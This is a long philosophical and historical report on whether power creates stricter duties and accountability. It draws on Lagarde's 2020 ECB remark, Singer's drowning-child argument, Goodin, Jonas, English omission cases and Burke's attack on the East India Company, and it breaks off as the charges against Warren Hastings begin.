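# Power, responsibility and decentralisation: should those with more power over others be held to a stricter standard?

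## What it means to match responsibility to power

A common view in ethics, law and politics is that people with power over others owe them something for it, and owe more as the power grows. Its supporters apply it to parents, judges, army officers, companies and states. Critics reply that the same moral code applies to everybody, or that people are responsible only for the harm they do, however powerful they are. People also disagree about power that many share, as voters in a democracy do, because sharing power might also divide the responsibility, perhaps until nobody has much.

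A neighbour who says that holding down Italy's borrowing costs is not a central bank's job does no harm. Christine Lagarde told journalists much the same thing on 12 March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, as president of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Lagarde's words, in the transcript in Lagarde and de Guindos (2020), *Press Conference*, were "we are not here to close spreads". A spread is the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a riskier government. Italy's ten-year borrowing cost rose from about 1.4% to above 1.8% during the press conference, which lasted less than an hour, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *ECB Throws Italian Bonds to the Bears*. Italy's president issued a rare rebuke, as Smith (2020) reported in *ECB's Lagarde to coronavirus-ravaged Italy*. Lagarde went straight to a television interview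 to repair the damage, and the ECB added the new statement to the transcript as a footnote.

The remark probably did not cause the whole rise. The rate had closed at 1.19% the day before, so roughly a third of the day's climb came before Lagarde spoke, and stock markets around the world were having their worst day since 1987. Still, central bankers' words seem to move prices. In *ECB Communication and its Impact on Financial Markets*, Istrefi, Odendahl and Sestieri (2022) studied about 4,400 occasions, mostly speeches and interviews, when ECB officials spoke between policy meetings from 1999 to 2024. They found significant market movements around many of them.

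Lagarde's remark was not false either. The ECB's main task is to keep prices stable, and Dawn's *European Central Bank rushes to clear up Lagarde stumble on virus response* called her answer technically correct. If she did something wrong, it was saying a defensible thing carelessly when her position meant that carelessness could cost other people money.

### Power over other people

Philosophers distinguish *power to* from *power over*. Power to is ability: the neighbour has the power to speak, to vote and to sell the house. Power over is a relation in which one person can change what others can do, have or know, whether or not they agree. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, an essay mainly about power that people exercise through computers, illustrates this with two employees of rival firms, Alice and Bob. Alice can break Bob's arm, which makes his life worse directly. She can threaten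 to break it unless he hands over his firm's secrets, so that he can no longer keep quiet without being harmed. Or she can show him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society, and so change what he believes and wants. That last method might be honest, so having power over somebody is not in itself wrong.

In a companion paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar defines power more narrowly as one-way control, which the people subject to it cannot return. Two neighbours who can each block the other's driveway have power over each other in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. This matters for accountability because people who can retaliate have less need for a third party's protection.

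"More power" can also mean several things. Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and lasting the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). A parent has power of great degree and scope over one small child. Lagarde's remark moved an interest rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, but it did so for a country of some 60 million people. Small effects can add up, so somebody who can influence each voter very slightly may decide a close election. These measures have no obvious common scale, so anyone who holds that duties grow with power has to say which kind of increase counts.

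### Duty, blame, liability and accountability

"Responsibility" is an even looser word, and Lagarde's case helps to distinguish its meanings. A *duty* is what an actor ought to do from now on, such as choosing words more carefully at the next press conference. *Blame* is a moral judgement on an actor for something it did or failed to do, such as calling the remark reckless. *Liability* means having to pay for or repair a harm, with or without blame; the ECB would be liable if it had to refund Italy's extra interest. *Accountability* means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

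Any of these can occur without the others. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may have to pay for the fence and deserve no blame. A minister who has done an excellent job still has to account for it to parliament. The view that responsibility should match power therefore contains several claims, and this is a useful way to divide them:

- Power creates duties.
- More power makes duties stricter.
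- More power calls for stronger institutions of accountability.

It is easy to accept that power creates duties when someone has taken on a role, as Lagarde had. It is harder to accept the capacity principle, that being able to prevent a harm can itself create a duty to do so. On the rival contribution principle, actors are responsible only for harms they cause or help to cause. The case for accountability does not depend on which principle is right, because someone who prefers the contribution principle can still want strong courts and inspectors to watch the powerful, who can cause more harm.

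Perhaps Lagarde and the neighbour have the same duty, to take as much care as the likely effects of their words call for, and Lagarde has to do more to meet it only because her words have larger effects. On that reading, the claim about stricter duties means only that one standard applies to everybody and requires more of people with more power.

Lazar gives a reason to think that power brings extra demands. Even when its holders use it well, power over others leaves people open to interference, places some above others and lets a few set terms that everyone must live by. Good results may outweigh these objections without answering them. Lazar therefore sets three tests for justified power. The first is *what* its holders use it for, which must be good ends. The second is *how* they use it. They must keep within limits and follow consistent rules, and the people they affect must have a way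 to contest their decisions. The third is *who* they are. They must have the right to the power, which in Lazar's view normally comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it.

One of Lazar's examples shows how the tests differ. During the pandemic, Apple and Google developed the Bluetooth system that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not add to the manual tracing that health officials were doing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. A duty of care, however strict, would not give rise to this objection, because the companies may have met it.

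Lazar cites the philosopher Richard Arneson for the opposing view that using power wisely is enough to entitle someone to it. They disagree about whether people lose anything when someone they never chose and cannot question governs them well. Lazar thinks people do lose something, but allows that a sufficiently important end can justify acting without authority. That seems right, so failing the tests of how power is used and who holds it is a strong reason against exercising that power, but does not always rule it out.

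### Who answers to whom

One can also want more accountability for the powerful without wanting stricter duties for them. Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, held this view, and he wrote the most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", in an argument about how to write history. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of 1887, he complained that Mandell Creighton, a clergyman writing a history of the papacy, had been too gentle with the popes who built the Inquisition. Creighton wanted to give rulers the benefit of the doubt. Acton answered that any presumption should be against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". But he insisted on the same inflexible moral code for a pope as for a common murderer. He thought historians should be more suspicious of people with more power, and that it was more important for somebody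 to judge them, because no court had tried these men.

Creighton's reply is less famous but deserves some weight. Creighton wrote that people in great affairs act as representatives of an institution, and that wrongdoing on its behalf is still wrongdoing but "not quite the same as personal wrongdoing". Popes in particular had less freedom than their office suggested. This is mostly a point about blame, and one can accept it and still hold the powerful to stricter duties. Lagarde may have had both a heavier duty than the neighbour and a better excuse. Smith notes that the ECB's chief banking supervisor was absent that day, so Lagarde had to explain the whole rescue package without the person responsible for an important part of it.

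Acton's historian judges people who are dead, and it is doubtful whether that counts as holding them to account. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, would require more. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, a person or body such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, and another body may impose them. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually has to leave the remedy to parliament. But if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

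This definition excludes many things that people call accountability. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting the public before acting is not enough either, because accountability concerns conduct that the actor can already be asked to defend. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) later distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality that officials can have, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense relevant to the claim that more power calls for stronger institutions.

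Magna Carta, the charter that English barons won from their king in 1215, contained an early mechanism for holding power to account. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, highlights clause 61, under which the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number as a forum to hold the king to account. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and if none came, the twenty-five could use force. They could threaten this because the barons had soldiers. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, argue more generally that those who hold the powerful to account need power themselves. This is a problem for anyone who wants accountability to rise with power, because the actors who most need to answer to a strong forum are also the best able to resist one.

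Stronger accountability also has drawbacks. Bovens warns that overly rigorous control can turn public agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". A parliament that could punish a central bank for every unpopular interest rate would soon be setting interest rates itself. The ECB's *Accountability* describes accountability as the necessary counterpart of independence. Under the European treaties, the ECB answers primarily to the European Parliament, where its officials, above all the president, must explain and justify the bank's collective decisions.

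Whether the European Parliament is the right forum depends on who has the right to judge the powerful, which is the central question of Grant and Keohane's article. They describe two answers. In the *delegation* model, the right belongs to those who entrusted the actor with its power, and abuse means breaking that trust. In the *participation* model, it belongs to those whom the actor's decisions affect, on the ground that nobody else both knows their interests as well and cares about them as much as they do. A national election satisfies both models, because the voters who give the government its power are also the people it governs.

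Outside national politics, who should hold an institution to account can depend on which of the two models is used. Governments created the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, and its largest funders control its board. Under the delegation model, the bank should answer to officials such as the US Treasury Secretary, while under the participation model it should answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change.

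Many powerful actors, including multinational companies, never received their power from anyone in particular, so under the delegation model nobody is entitled to judge them. The participation model, by contrast, gives too many people a say. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and everyone affected by world interest rates could join the ECB's discussions. Institutions could instead give affected people a lesser role, such as a right to comment on a rule before it takes effect. Grant and Keohane suggest measures of this kind.

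### When many people hold the power

Decentralisation means spreading control over decisions among many people or bodies. The ECB already does this to a degree. Lagarde alone made the remark about spreads, but the bank's Governing Council had unanimously agreed that day's rescue package, which included €120 billion of extra asset purchases.

Spreading control in this way may reduce the power of the whole group. If each member of a council has a veto, the council will probably do less, both to harm outsiders and to help them. Or the group may stay as powerful as before while each member's share of responsibility shrinks, as ten friends who split a restaurant bill each pay a tenth. Or spreading control may reduce neither the group's power nor each member's responsibility. If ten people together push a stranger's car off a cliff, each of them may have to answer for the whole car.

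The answer could also differ between duty, blame, liability and accountability. Blame, for instance, may not divide as easily as money. Accountability also has a practical difficulty, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands: when many people have handled a decision, outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what. A forum can then hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any single member, or each member in proportion to what they did. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally adequate. In a fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, it would be wrong to treat a statistician who merely processed data like the director who ordered secret accounts. But this approach requires the forum to know what each person did.

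## The lone rescuer and the newborn child: does being able to help create a duty?

Much of the appeal of the capacity principle comes from one example. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He can wade in and pull the child out, and at worst he will get his clothes muddy. He did not push the child in, he is not a relative, and nobody pays him to watch the pond. Nearly everyone thinks he must still go in, and the contribution principle does not obviously explain why.

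### The argument from the pond

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer used this example to reach a much less comfortable conclusion. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain, one of the more generous countries, had given less than £15 million, though it had already spent more than £275 million on Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

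Singer's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money that they would otherwise spend on things they do not need.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong of them not to.

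Singer does not defend the first premise, which few people would deny. The third is the factual claim that relief organisations can turn money into help. Singer thought this was true because expert supervisors on the spot could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as to someone on the donor's own street.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Giving something up, in Singer's sense, includes causing a comparable harm, doing something wrong in itself and failing to promote a comparable good. In Singer's weaker version, people ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Suppose the man could reach the child only by breaking both his legs. Broken legs matter less than a life, so the stronger version seems to require him to do it, while the weaker version allows him to refuse. In an interview with Marshall,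 the philosopher Fiona Woollard was inclined to think that nobody has to break their own legs to save the child, and most people would probably agree. Singer accepts the stronger version, but needs only the weaker one for the argument about famine.

It is less clear how much the pond case proves. Someone could agree that the man must wade in but explain his duty by a narrower rule, such as that people must help in emergencies they come across. Singer answers that such a rule would discriminate against people merely for being far away. That is a good reason to doubt that distance matters in itself, but the narrower rule might have other advantages, such as being possible to live by. So the pond case is good evidence for the capacity principle, that being able to help can create a duty, but weaker evidence for Singer's own principle, that it does so whenever the sacrifice is small enough.

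### Changing the rescue

A bystander's duty to rescue the child depends on what the other bystanders will do, not on how many there are. Suppose twenty people are standing around the pond and none of them moves. Singer thinks it absurd that any of them should owe the child less because the other nineteen are doing nothing. The child is in as much danger as if only one person were there, and is just as easy to rescue. But if one of the twenty is already in the water and about to reach the child, the rest may stay where they are.

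Singer uses this point against the argument that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everybody in a similar position gave that much. The conclusion would follow if everybody did give £5. Since they will not, somebody who gives more will prevent more suffering.

A crowd still has to coordinate, which a lone rescuer does not. If twenty people all jump in, they may get in each other's way, and if each expects somebody else to go, the child will drown. Singer similarly concedes that people who act on reasonable but mistaken beliefs about each other may do worse than if they had all done a little less than they ought. People in a crowd therefore seem to have an additional duty to find out who is going in.

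Mumford and Anjum, in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a paper about causation that uses Spider-Man as its main example, hold that if the water is deep, the strongest swimmer present has more responsibility to attempt the rescue than the weaker ones. A strong swimmer is more likely to succeed, will probably be quicker, and is less likely to get into trouble. They also hold that if a rich man and a poor man both knowingly ignore a famine that they ought to relieve, both are to blame, but the rich man is more so. They admit that they are not sure what philosophical principle underlies this judgement.

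Perhaps the strong swimmer's greater duty at the lake does not need a special principle. Strength matters there because it improves the chance of success and reduces the risk to the rescuer. In the shallow pond, where any adult can stand, an Olympic swimmer has no greater duty than a man who cannot swim. Extra power therefore adds to a duty only when it makes possible a better rescue, or one that demands less of the rescuer. The weak swimmer at the lake must still do something, and may have to shout, throw a rope or fetch help. The same standard, to do what one reasonably can, applies to both swimmers and requires more of the strong one. By that standard, the rich man is more to blame because he let more people die to avoid a smaller sacrifice.

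### Acts and omissions

Mumford and Anjum deny that failing to prevent a harm counts as causing it. If it did, defenders of the contribution principle could explain the pond case by arguing that a man who walks past helps to cause the death, and the two principles would largely coincide. Mumford and Anjum describe a tug of war between evenly matched teams of philosophers and theologians, which the theologians win after one philosopher gives up and leaves. On their account, the theologians' pulling causes the whole of the victory, and the philosopher's departure is only the occasion for it. But someone can be responsible for an outcome without causing it. The other philosophers may still hold their colleague responsible for the defeat, because staying would have prevented it.

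Leaving the rope is also an act, which suggests that the difference between moving and keeping still is not the important one. Woollard treats the distinction between acts and omissions as separate from the one between doing and allowing harm. Someone who cancels a regular payment to a charity acts, but she merely allows harm, because she only stops her own money from helping. The contribution principle is about doing harm in Woollard's sense.

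A person can accept the capacity principle and still think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. For example, they can think that drowning a child is far worse than letting a child drown, but that both are wrong.

### People who depend on each other

The man at the pond is a stranger to the child. Most people think they owe much more to their own children, friends and clients than to strangers, and a common explanation is that they took on these duties voluntarily. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues instead that people acquire special duties to others "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to their choices (quoted in *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the book).

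Vulnerability in this sense is a relation between people. Lotz (2017), in *Parental vulnerability*, explains that for Goodin a person is vulnerable *to* an agent who can choose whether to cause or avert a harm. The more control you have over what happens to me, and the more it matters to me, the more vulnerable I am to you and the greater your responsibility. My vulnerability to you is roughly your power over me, described from my side, so Goodin's account is a fairly direct argument that duties grow with power.

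Promises look like the hardest case for Goodin, since they are the standard example of a duty that people choose. Suppose you don't book a taxi to hospital because you are relying on a friend's promise to drive you. According to *Promises and Contracts*, another essay on the book, Goodin accepts that the friend's duty arose from a voluntary commitment, but thinks it is binding because the commitment made you vulnerable. This explains why breaking a promise is worse when somebody has staked more on it. It explains less well why many people think they should keep a promise on which nobody relies, such as one made in private to a dying person.

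Parents fit Goodin's account more easily. *Parental Responsibility*, from the same series of essays, reports his view that promises and contracts are an implausible model for what parents owe their children. A couple who never planned to have a baby have made no commitment to anyone, but their baby still needs to be fed.

Goodin's principle needs limits. A café owner may be extremely vulnerable to a rival's decision to open next door, yet the rival has no duty to stay away. Presumably other people do not have to protect the owner's interest in keeping all the customers. If so, vulnerability alone does not determine what people owe each other, and we also need a theory of which interests deserve protection.

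Dependence can also be mutual. Lotz points out that children can hurt their parents, sometimes physically, and cites a study of London police data that found 1,892 reported cases of teenage violence against parents in one year. Lotz still thinks the relationship is always unequal, because young children lack things that adults have.

### Jonas and the newborn

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, came to a similar view by thinking about technology. In Jonas (1981), *The concept of responsibility*, his starting point was that modern technology had changed what human beings can do, and that ethics has to match the kinds of power it governs. His main book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, takes parents and statesmen as its two models of responsibility. The underlying argument goes roughly like this:

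- Every living thing works to keep itself alive, so its existence has value for it, and Jonas holds that this makes its existence good in itself.
- Whatever is good in itself has a claim to exist, and the claim becomes an "ought" for any being that can recognise it and act on it.
- The claim falls on a particular person when the living thing is vulnerable and within that person's power.

*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) quotes Jonas's remark that this exposure to someone's power may arise by accident or, "all the more binding", by that person's own choice. So Jonas thinks a duty can exist without a chosen role, but choosing one strengthens it.

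A newborn child is the clearest instance. It will die unless somebody looks after it, and it can offer nothing in return and has made no agreement with anybody. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes Jonas's description of the newborn as a being "whose mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". Jonas believed that in this case a fact and a duty coincide, so anyone who looks at the child can see what to do.

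Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes this as a reversal of an older idea of responsibility. People once had to justify themselves to whoever held power over them, whether God, a sovereign or the law, whereas in Jonas's account the powerful have to justify themselves to the vulnerable. The idea is attractive, but it does not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a baby cannot question its parents or impose consequences on them. Another person or body has to do that on the baby's behalf.

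Critics have mostly attacked the first two steps. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel nothing in front of a newborn, which would make the duty less self-evident than Jonas supposed. Such people might be failing to notice something, so the objection is not decisive, but it weakens an argument that depends on everyone seeing the same thing. Chernilo finds Jonas's appeal to the moral authority of nature "rather naive, indeed troubling". *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation about Jonas's further claim that humanity ought to go on existing, concludes that his argument fails as it stands but can be partly repaired.

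The duty to the newborn probably survives these criticisms, because it relies on less metaphysics. It is enough that dying would be very bad for the baby and that somebody nearby can easily prevent it. But the example is a weak test of the contribution principle, because parents usually caused the baby to exist and so to need care, and a defender of the principle can say that this is why they owe it something. A better test is a baby left on a stranger's doorstep. The stranger did nothing to put it there but still must not close the door on it, at least until someone else has come to take care of it.

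Caring for a newborn is also a poor model for a statesman's responsibility. Chernilo notes that Jonas doubted whether democracies could restrain themselves enough to protect future generations, and was willing to accept rule by well-meaning experts as a lesser evil. Adults, unlike babies, can object to what others do for their good, so Lazar's test of who has the right to hold power applies to a government even when it takes excellent care of people.

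### From "can" to "ought"

Philosophers commonly accept that *ought implies can*, which means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. This principle does not imply its converse, *can implies ought*, which would give people a duty to do whatever they are able to do.

Mumford and Anjum hold that ability may bring a responsibility, and that if somebody ought to do something, being more able to do it increases the responsibility. They do not hold that "can" always implies "ought", which would be absurd. They observe that people are able to talk all day without stopping, or to strangle passers-by, and have no responsibility to do either.

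Jonas seems to go further. In a sentence Chernilo quotes, he wrote that anyone able to bear responsibility is bound to bear it, and that the ability alone is enough. Chernilo sums this up as "we must because we can". But the ability Jonas mentions is the ability to be responsible at all, which rocks lack. It is plausible that a being that can recognise duties has some duties, but this leaves open which of its abilities it must use.

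The capacity principle lies between the two slogans. Being able to help creates a duty only when somebody faces a serious harm, the agent can prevent it without an unacceptable burden, and nobody else will.

### The woman in the spare room

English criminal law mostly follows the rival view, that a person must help only if a special relationship or past action gives them a duty. A passer-by who lets a stranger's child drown commits no crime in England, though many other countries require strangers to attempt a rescue. A job can create the duty. In 1902 a court found a railway gatekeeper named Pittwood guilty of manslaughter after he failed to close a level-crossing gate and a train hit a cart, killing its driver. Having caused the danger can also create the duty, which is the contribution principle applied to a failure to act. In *Regina v Evans (Gemma)* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that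 people who help to create a situation that they know, or ought to know, has become life-threatening to someone must normally take reasonable steps to save that person.

*Regina v Stone and Dobinson* (1977) showed that a person can acquire a duty of care by doing very little. John Stone and Gwendoline Dobinson lived with Stone's elderly, anorexic sister, Fanny, who became too ill to look after herself. She died in their home of toxaemia and starvation, her body covered with infected bedsores. A jury convicted Stone and Dobinson of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane said the situation was not "analogous to the drowning stranger", because the two had made efforts to care for Fanny. The jury could therefore find that they had assumed a duty, and that once Fanny was helpless they had to summon help or care for her themselves. The court took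 into account that Fanny was Stone's blood relative and, according to LawTeacher's summary, that Dobinson had washed her and provided food.

Washing and feeding someone is very different from signing a contract. The court's reasoning also implies that someone in Dobinson's position who had ignored Fanny from the beginning might have owed her nothing. Goodin's account avoids this awkward consequence, because Fanny was helpless in their house and depended on them to call a doctor, whether or not either of them had ever washed her.

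*Duties to Care*, a later study of the case, says that it remains controversial partly because the defendants were themselves vulnerable and disabled, and had learning difficulties. If taking on the role creates the duty, the role view has trouble explaining why that should matter. The capacity principle explains it easily. If Stone and Dobinson could not understand how ill Fanny was, or how to get help, they had less power to save her than other people would have had, so they had less of a duty and deserved less blame for failing in it.

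*The Ethics of Omission* (2019), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, uses the same case to argue that power does not cause responsibility. On this view, the two often go together because consent produces both at the same time. A woman who agrees to work as a lifeguard, for example, gets a boat and a duty to watch the water, but her agreement creates the duty, not the boat. Many public offices do work this way. Christine Lagarde acquired both the power to move Italy's borrowing costs and the duty to be careful about it by accepting her job.

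Consent cannot be the only source of duties, because some people have duties that come with power they never agreed to have. The man at the pond never agreed to be the only person in reach of a drowning child, and neither did the stranger who found a baby on the doorstep agree to be the one who could help, but both have duties. A defender of the consent view could reply that these duties are trivial beside the lifeguard's, and that the large and lasting ones all come from consent. Parents who never planned to have children are a fairly strong counterexample, since their duties are both large and lasting.

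Roles still matter because they settle who has to act and how much risk they must accept. A lifeguard has to swim out in conditions that would excuse everyone else on the beach. *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) treats special duties as ways of assigning general duties to particular agents. On this view, everyone on the beach has a duty to see that swimmers do not drown, and appointing a lifeguard is an efficient way to meet it. If the lifeguard has gone home, the general duty falls back on whoever is there. Goodin argues similarly that each state has the task of protecting its own citizens, but that refugees, whom no state is protecting, still have a claim on other states.

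### Does the principle ask too much?

Singer's stronger version would require people in rich countries to go on giving until another pound would cause them as much suffering as it prevented. Singer admits that, given the current state of the world, people would have to work full time to relieve suffering. Critics see this as a reason to reject the principle, but Singer sees it as a criticism of the way people live, and argues that what most people condemn is no guide to what is wrong.

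Two other philosophers, Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, had the more practical worry that ordinary people may stop obeying a moral code altogether if it asks for far more than they can manage. Singer replies that what people can manage depends heavily on what those around them expect. Where giving away 5% of a large income counts as very generous, a proposal to give away half looks ridiculous. He adds that the worry affects only what to require of other people, not what anyone ought to do. In this report's terms, it might be a mistake to blame people for failing in a duty they nevertheless have.

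The most serious form of the worry is about repetition, and these replies do not answer it. Rescuing one child ruins a set of clothes. Somebody who passes a new drowning child every few minutes for the rest of their life, and always stops, will have no job, no friends and no sleep, although no single rescue required much sacrifice. Whether the weaker version of Singer's principle is demanding depends on whether we count the sacrifices one at a time or all together. Counting them together seems more reasonable, because people have to live with the total. That limits what any individual owes, though the limit is probably much higher than the one most people observe.

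The limit protects people's ability to have lives of their own. A government has no such life to protect, though its taxpayers do, and Britain could have spent a few million pounds more on the refugees without sacrificing anything of that kind. So the objection may be weaker for powerful institutions than for individuals.

It can also seem unfair to expect capable people to make up for everyone else's failures. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults are standing by the pond. One adult saves a child, and the other does nothing. Must the first adult go back in for the other child? The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that when many people could help, each has to do only a fair share. If a child dies because others did not do their share, they are at fault, and nobody can reasonably denounce the person who did. Pettit separates this from the question of what would be best to do.

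This view is appealing as an account of blame, most of which the idle adult does deserve. But it is hard to accept as an account of duty, because the second child is still in the water and has treated nobody unfairly. The first adult can legitimately complain about the idle one, and could perhaps demand help with the cleaning bill, but only after the rescue. Fairness becomes more important when the same people fail year after year. Some critics object that private charity lets governments escape their responsibilities. Singer points out that this objection assumes governments do less when individuals give more, which would need evidence.

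Finally, if ability creates duties, people might avoid duties by not acquiring the ability. They could refuse to learn first aid, for instance, and then truthfully say that they had no power to help. Mumford and Anjum answer that somebody who does not know first aid has no duty to administer it, but may have had an earlier duty to learn it. People could then blame them for not having learnt. This reply works for skills that are easy to learn and often useful, but nobody can have a duty to acquire every power that might one day save a life. Basing duties on roles would not remove the problem, because it would give people a reason to avoid taking in sick relatives.

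Avoiding power over others, or giving it up, is not always bad. According to Lotz, Goodin objects to relationships in which one side has sole and discretionary control over something the other vitally needs, even if the stronger side behaves well. Goodin (1985), *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, therefore defends the welfare state as a better way of meeting some duties than individual help. For example, a widow with a legal right to a pension does not have to stay on good terms with a rich neighbour to eat.

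## The East India Company and the trial of Warren Hastings: power held on trust

The East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India, had more of the discretionary control that Goodin objects to than almost any other organisation. Edmund Burke, in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, told the House of Commons that in all its territory there was "not a man who eats a mouthful of rice but by permission of" the Company. Burke was arguing for a bill to take that power away, and he exaggerated. But by his estimate the Company ruled about thirty million people, more than four times the population of Great Britain. It also collected £7 million a year from its territories and commanded sixty thousand soldiers.

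### How a company came to tax Bengal

The Company set up trading posts on the Indian coast in the seventeenth century. It became a political power by winning battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, which gave it control of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains. In 1765 the Mughal emperor made this official by granting it the right to collect taxes there. The nawab, the emperor's governor, kept formal charge of civil administration.

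So the Company had the money and the strongest army, while a much weaker ruler had the duty of governing. The crops failed in 1769 and 1770, and the famine killed between one and ten million people. Warren Hastings, who took charge of the Company's government in Bengal in 1772, reported that year that the Company had still collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. On the contribution principle, the Company was to blame for taking money from starving people, though not for the drought. On the capacity principle, it also ought to have fed them.

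The Company's rise had also left other people less able to help. Burke described how rulers in the Carnatic, in the south, had maintained reservoirs and kept stores of money for dry years. The nawab of Arcot, the Company's ally, plundered their castles with its support, and the reservoirs decayed. Someone who takes away other people's means of rescue has a stronger duty to rescue than a bystander who is merely strong. A defender of the contribution principle can accept this too.

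The Company answered to its shareholders, who elected twenty-four directors in London, while the people it taxed had no vote. Parliament stepped in only after a financial crisis in 1772, when the Company needed a government loan. In the preamble to the Regulating Act of 1773, reproduced in Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *India*, Parliament justified the Act by citing abuses that had injured public credit and the Company's commercial interests, but did not mention harm to Bengalis. The Act banned the Company's employees from taking presents and made the Company answerable, in theory, to the government as well as to its shareholders. An account from NJIT, an American university, describes the Act's clauses as exceptionally vague.

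The Act also put a governor-general and four counsellors in charge of Bengal, and they had to decide by majority vote. Hastings, the first governor-general, spent much of his time trying not to be outvoted, and in 1780 he wounded one of the counsellors, Philip Francis, in a duel. Two other opponents died and Francis went home, and by 1781 only two men were left on the council. Since the governor-general had the casting vote, Hastings could now decide every question himself, even though Parliament had meant five people to share power.

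Burke also valued shared power because it left written records. From 1772, councils in six districts had managed the revenue, and their members had to record their reasons and dissents. A careful reader in London could use these minutes to judge what was happening in India. Such records ease Bovens's problem of many hands, because written dissents give a forum the evidence it needs. Hastings's government abolished the councils in 1781, although the directors had ordered it not to alter them without permission.

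### Burke's argument

Burke thought that by 1783 the Company's shareholders were protecting its officials instead of holding them to account. The shares that qualified someone to be a director were worth about £2,500 and earned about £160 a year, but a director's son, newly arrived in Bengal, might sell a single contract for £40,000. People therefore bought shares for the votes, and used the votes to protect officials who had made fortunes in India or could help others to make them. In May 1782 the Commons resolved that the directors should recall Hastings. After months of inquiry the directors agreed, but shareholders, who Burke said had not looked at a single paper, met and ordered them to reverse their decision.

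The bill before the Commons, which the minister Charles James Fox had introduced, would have transferred the government of British India to commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents said that this violated the Company's chartered rights. Burke conceded that the Company had a charter and had paid for it honestly. But he distinguished it from Magna Carta, which restrained power, whereas the Company's charter created power. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

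1. People are naturally equal, so political power over them, and any commercial privilege that excludes them, is artificial.
2. Whoever holds such power or privilege must use it ultimately for the benefit of the people under it.
3. It is therefore "in the strictest sense a trust", and not the holder's private property.
4. Every trustee must be accountable, and a trust ends when the trustee substantially departs from its purpose.

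The second step is the most doubtful. A prison governor has great power over prisoners, mainly for the benefit of everybody else. Burke could answer that prisoners also gain from living under a system of law, but this relies on a loose reading of "ultimately". The step is more convincing for a government's power over a whole population, because Bengal had no larger public for whose sake the Company could rule Bengalis. The obvious other beneficiaries were the Company's shareholders and the British public, and Burke's premise of natural equality rules out sacrificing thirty million people to them.

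Burke thought the Company should answer to Parliament, which had given it the trust and which alone could understand the scale of the abuse and pass laws against it. This is Grant and Keohane's delegation model. But the trust was supposed to benefit people in India, and Burke gave them no part in judging whether it did.

He also used the contribution principle against Parliament. Because Parliament had authorised the Company's power, its members would be accomplices if they let the abuse continue. They might have had an excuse to stand aside if Parliament had had nothing to do with the charter. Members could not plead that the Company had bought its rights either, because Parliament had sold "our authority, not our control".

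Burke did not object to merchants governing a country, because he had known some with the abilities of great statesmen, as well as statesmen with the character of pedlars. Before voting to take away the Company's power, he wanted proof that the abuse affected something important and was great, habitual and incurable. This high standard is probably sensible for removing a government, since the replacement may be worse. It would be a poor test for milder measures such as audits, which ought to begin before an abuse becomes habitual.

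The House of Lords rejected Fox's bill, according to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, and a new government under William Pitt passed a milder one. Pitt's Act left the Company its trade and its right to appoint officials, but created a Board of Control of six government appointees. The board could see all the Company's papers and send the directors orders that in practice they had to obey, as History Home's *1784 India Act* explains. Officials also had to disclose their property. The board could now intervene while the directors were still making decisions, but the people of Bengal gained no say in those decisions.

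### The charges against Hastings

Hastings returned to England in 1785, and Burke persuaded the Commons to impeach him, which meant that the Commons prosecuted and the Lords judged. The trial opened in Westminster Hall in February 1788. There were many charges, but these were among the most important:

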